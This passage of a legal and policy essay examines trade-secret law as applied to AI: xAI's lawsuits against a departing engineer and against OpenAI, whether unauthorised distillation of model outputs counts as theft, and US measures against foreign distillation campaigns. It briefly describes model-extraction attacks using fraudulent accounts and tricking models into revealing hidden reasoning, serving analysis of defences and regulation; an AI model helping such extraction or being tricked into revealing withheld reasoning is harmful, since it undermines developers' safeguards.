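A person *misappropriates* a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that it came through *improper means*. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, breaking a duty of secrecy and persuading someone else to break one. Using or disclosing a secret is also misappropriation if the person knew or should have known that it came through improper means, or from someone with a duty to protect it.

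Reverse engineering and independent discovery do not count as improper means. All state trade-secret laws permit reverse engineering too, according to the ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook for lawyers. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives its owner no claim against someone who discovers the same thing independently, and protection ends once the information is generally known. If a commercial laboratory had already made the Olmo team's learning-rate finding and kept it secret, it would have lost much of that secret when the team published.

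### xAI against its engineer

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has brought two lawsuits that test how these rules apply to people who change jobs. The first, in August 2025, was against Xuechen Li, one of its earliest engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) sets out the company's allegations.

Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares in July 2025. On 25 July, the day of the second sale, he allegedly copied confidential files to his own devices. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of security logs. Google took far longer to discover Ding's copying.

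According to xAI, Li admitted the theft at meetings on 14 and 15 August, with a criminal lawyer present, and in a handwritten note. He later handed over his devices, but xAI says he had changed the password to an account containing the files. The company claims the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of research.

Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still going on in June 2026, according to Kashmira Konduparty of The American Bazaar, citing Reuters. If xAI's account is right, its legal claim is fairly simple, because an employee who copies secret files in breach of a duty to protect them has acquired them by improper means, even if no one uses them.

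### xAI against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain source code and other secrets. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI received or used any secret. To rule on such a request, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The rulings that followed therefore don't establish what happened inside either company.

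In late January 2026, Judge Rita Lin said she was inclined to dismiss xAI's entire case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). She dismissed it on 24 February but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Lin wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Even if the employees had stolen secrets, xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced them to do so or that they used the secrets in their new jobs.

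xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, on the grounds that it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

The amended complaint focused on Li, who had allegedly revealed confidential information while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently. xAI had described "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects and working out where Li would fit best, as attempts to obtain secrets. Treating them that way would "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Konduparty adds that Lin found no sign that OpenAI's staff knew Li had disclosed anything confidential. OpenAI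 says that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets.

This seems to be the right reading of the statute, which requires knowledge, or at least a reason to know. An interviewer who asks for Grok's exact training settings, knowing they are confidential, may still be persuading the candidate to break a duty of secrecy. But the ruling gives a developer little protection against elicitation through open questions.

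The ruling also makes it hard for companies like xAI to get evidence that a rival used their secrets. The rival holds most of that evidence, and a company whose case fails this early usually can't demand to see it. Even if xAI had got further, proving use would have been one of the hardest parts of the case, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out, because a finished model doesn't reveal which training method produced it.

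Chinese law helps the owner more here. Since 2019, Chinese courts have been able to require the accused company to prove its innocence once the owner offers initial evidence, for instance that the company had access to a secret and used substantially the same information. xAI would still have needed some evidence that its secrets were used, but much less than full proof.

American law protects departing researchers in other ways. A federal court can't bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know, and California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A developer there can forbid a former employee to reveal a secret setting, but it generally can't stop them from joining a competitor that would like to know it.

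### Customers, false names and leaked files

A customer who trains a model on another model's answers, openly and under its own name, may be breaking its contract, but the case that it has misappropriated a trade secret is weaker. The developer chose to sell the answers, and learning from a product is ordinarily lawful reverse engineering. Promising not to train on the answers doesn't oblige the customer to keep them secret. The same reasoning applies to someone who calculates the width of a model's last layer using an account opened honestly.

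European law gives the contract more weight. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is generally lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A ban on reverse engineering in a developer's terms could therefore make the same calculation an unlawful acquisition of a trade secret, at least where national law lets the developer enforce the ban.

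Someone who opens accounts under false identities has a weaker defence in the United States too, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But the developer still has to show that the copier obtained a secret, since using a false name doesn't make public information secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that prosecutors might do better with charges of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Either way, prosecutors would have difficulty bringing anyone in China to trial.

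Whether someone can lawfully use a leaked file may depend on when they obtained it. Someone who receives a trade secret by accident, and learns this before materially changing their position, can be liable for using or disclosing it afterwards. A competitor who downloaded the Claude Code source in the first few minutes, knowing that Anthropic had published it by mistake, might have been liable. But the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, requires that the information be "actually secret". Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the code met this requirement after people had spent hours copying and discussing it in public. Copyright would still stop a rival from pasting the code into its own product, but not from using the ideas.

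### Is unauthorised distillation theft?

American officials and developers often call unauthorised distillation theft. Spelled out, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A developer spends heavily on its model and keeps secret what makes it good.
2. A distiller that collects enough answers acquires part of that secret.
3. It does so without permission and by dishonest means.
4. Acquiring a valuable secret in this way is theft.

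Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is the weakest, because the law may not protect a model's answers at all. The developer sells them to anyone with an account, so no single answer is secret. Copyright offers little protection, since American law requires a human author and a model's unedited answers don't have one. A student model also learns to behave like its teacher without revealing how the developer trained the teacher. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that it is a "novel question" whether outputs collected on this scale count as trade secrets.

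Compulife's website gave life-insurance quotes to anyone who asked, and a hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could misappropriate the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the competitors were liable.

The comparison with Compulife only partly helps the developers. Compulife's quotes were already in its database, and the hacker was rebuilding part of that database. But a language model composes its answers when asked, and a distiller doesn't end up with a copy of the weights. The comparison is closer for hidden reasoning. Developers withhold it from customers, which looks like a reasonable measure to keep it secret, and a distiller that tricks a model into revealing it has obtained something the developer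 never agreed to sell.

The third step is true of the large campaigns but not of every unauthorised distiller. Breaking a contract is a different wrong from stealing, and the usual remedy is compensation for the loss. If breaking the terms of service were enough to count as theft, a developer could create new kinds of theft by changing those terms.

Defenders of the argument can answer that these distillers did much more than ignore a clause. They lied about who they were, evaded a ban on use in China and replaced their accounts as fast as Anthropic closed them. This is a good answer, but it is a stronger objection to the deception than to the distillation. A company that used the same fake accounts to write marketing emails would also have deceived Anthropic, but nobody would say it had stolen the model.

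Many people also find the complaint hypocritical, since AI developers built their own models from other people's writing, mostly without asking. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February disclosures by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that people who think a developer infringed their copyright can sue it in an American court, but American developers have no practical way to sue a laboratory in China. It adds that, however the developers behaved, the government has its own reason to act because it wants to keep these abilities from the Chinese military.

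The charge of hypocrisy limits which arguments developers can use against distillation, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless, because both sides can be in the wrong. A developer that scraped websites against their terms can't consistently claim that training on material against its owner's terms is theft in itself. It can still object to how a distiller got the material. A federal judge made a similar distinction in a 2025 case against Anthropic, ruling that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones wasn't. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

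"Fraud" therefore describes most of these campaigns better than "theft". The developers' claim to have lost a secret is strongest for hidden reasoning, but no court has ruled on even that claim.

### What the US government has done

The government has acted without waiting for the courts. In a memorandum called NSTM-4, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of distillation campaigns. According to Defense One (2026), the memorandum went to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026 and names no companies.

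According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the government promised to tell AI companies about the distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

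Coordination between companies may be the most useful of the four commitments. According to Just Security, the developers were sharing little information about distillers because they weren't sure how much antitrust law allowed. Just Security proposes that the antitrust authorities issue a statement like their 2014 one, which reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

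The main bill aimed at distillers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or run networks of fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the *Entity List*, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In mid-November, supporters were still urging Congress to pass it, including Hansen (2026) in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

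| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Information sharing and advice | In force since 23 April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of attackers, possible sanctions | Through committee in April; still a bill in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST defines distillation attacks and writes voluntary guidance | Announced in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies stop using Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
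| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Defense Department stops using models from ten named Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Proposed; not law in mid-October |
| Commerce Department rule | Licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of American computing power abroad | In force since 19 November |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department hadn't put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. The October sanctions on Ding's company concerned stolen files rather than distillation.

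The strongest measures concern chips, and supporters of the House bill link them to distillation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes distillation as a loophole that lets Chinese companies get round the chip controls by copying American models instead of training their own. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also presents distillation as partly a way to offset those controls. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

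### Sanctions or better defences?

The case for sanctions is that distillers have little to lose. In March, Just Security described technical defences as "triage", because a banned distiller opens more accounts. It proposed putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List first, then restricting their access to American cloud computing, and freezing their assets only if they kept distilling. It admits that listed Chinese companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare minerals.

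Some evidence now suggests that the defences do more than Just Security expected. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same article reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Both accounts are anonymous, and Zhipu might prefer to blame American safeguards for a delay that had other causes. Still, they suggest that closing accounts and restricting chips can slow a distiller without a new law against distillation.

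### The risk to open research and competition

A law against distillation could also catch people who have done nothing like the Chinese campaigns. NSTM-4 itself calls distillation a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the AI Cyber Defense Act would first require NIST to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing around open models.

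The House bill, as introduced, doesn't treat training as an attack if the model's owner allows it. It protects only closed American models, so Moonshot's alleged use of OpenAI's open model wouldn't count. Extracting a model's abilities to train another model is an attack if it breaks terms that forbid such training, even if no fraud is involved. The bill also treats any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", wherever they live.

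Suppose a three-person company in Lisbon buys 5,000 answers under its own name and uses them to train an email sorter, although the terms forbid it. Under the bill's original wording, it could end up on the same public list as a company that used 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The government would probably ignore the small company, and the committee amended the bill before approving it. But a small company's lawyers would have to take the risk seriously, and so would a foreign academic who, without permission, trained a small model on Claude's answers to find out whether a defence works.

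The rule would also strengthen companies that are already ahead. A developer could forbid customers to train competing models, and a foreign start-up that broke this term would risk American sanctions as well as a lawsuit. An American start-up would face only the lawsuit, because the bill applies to foreigners. This difference makes sense as a way to slow down China, but it is strange in a law against theft.

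The bill's supporters can reply that the list and the sanctions are meant for large campaigns, and that the president's discretion over sanctions allows for leniency. It would be safer to write the limit into the law, so that it covers only extraction involving false identities, stolen credentials or evasion of a ban. All the large campaigns that Anthropic has described in detail would still be covered.

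Restrictions on the finished models affect more of the American industry. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Thinking Machines, the American laboratory that lawfully trained on Kimi's answers, might therefore be unable to sell the resulting model to the Defense Department. CTB with Zhou Zhou expects some companies that serve the government to avoid Chinese models altogether rather than work out which uses are safe. Sanctions that froze a Chinese developer's assets would create similar uncertainty for the many American products built on its open models. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.
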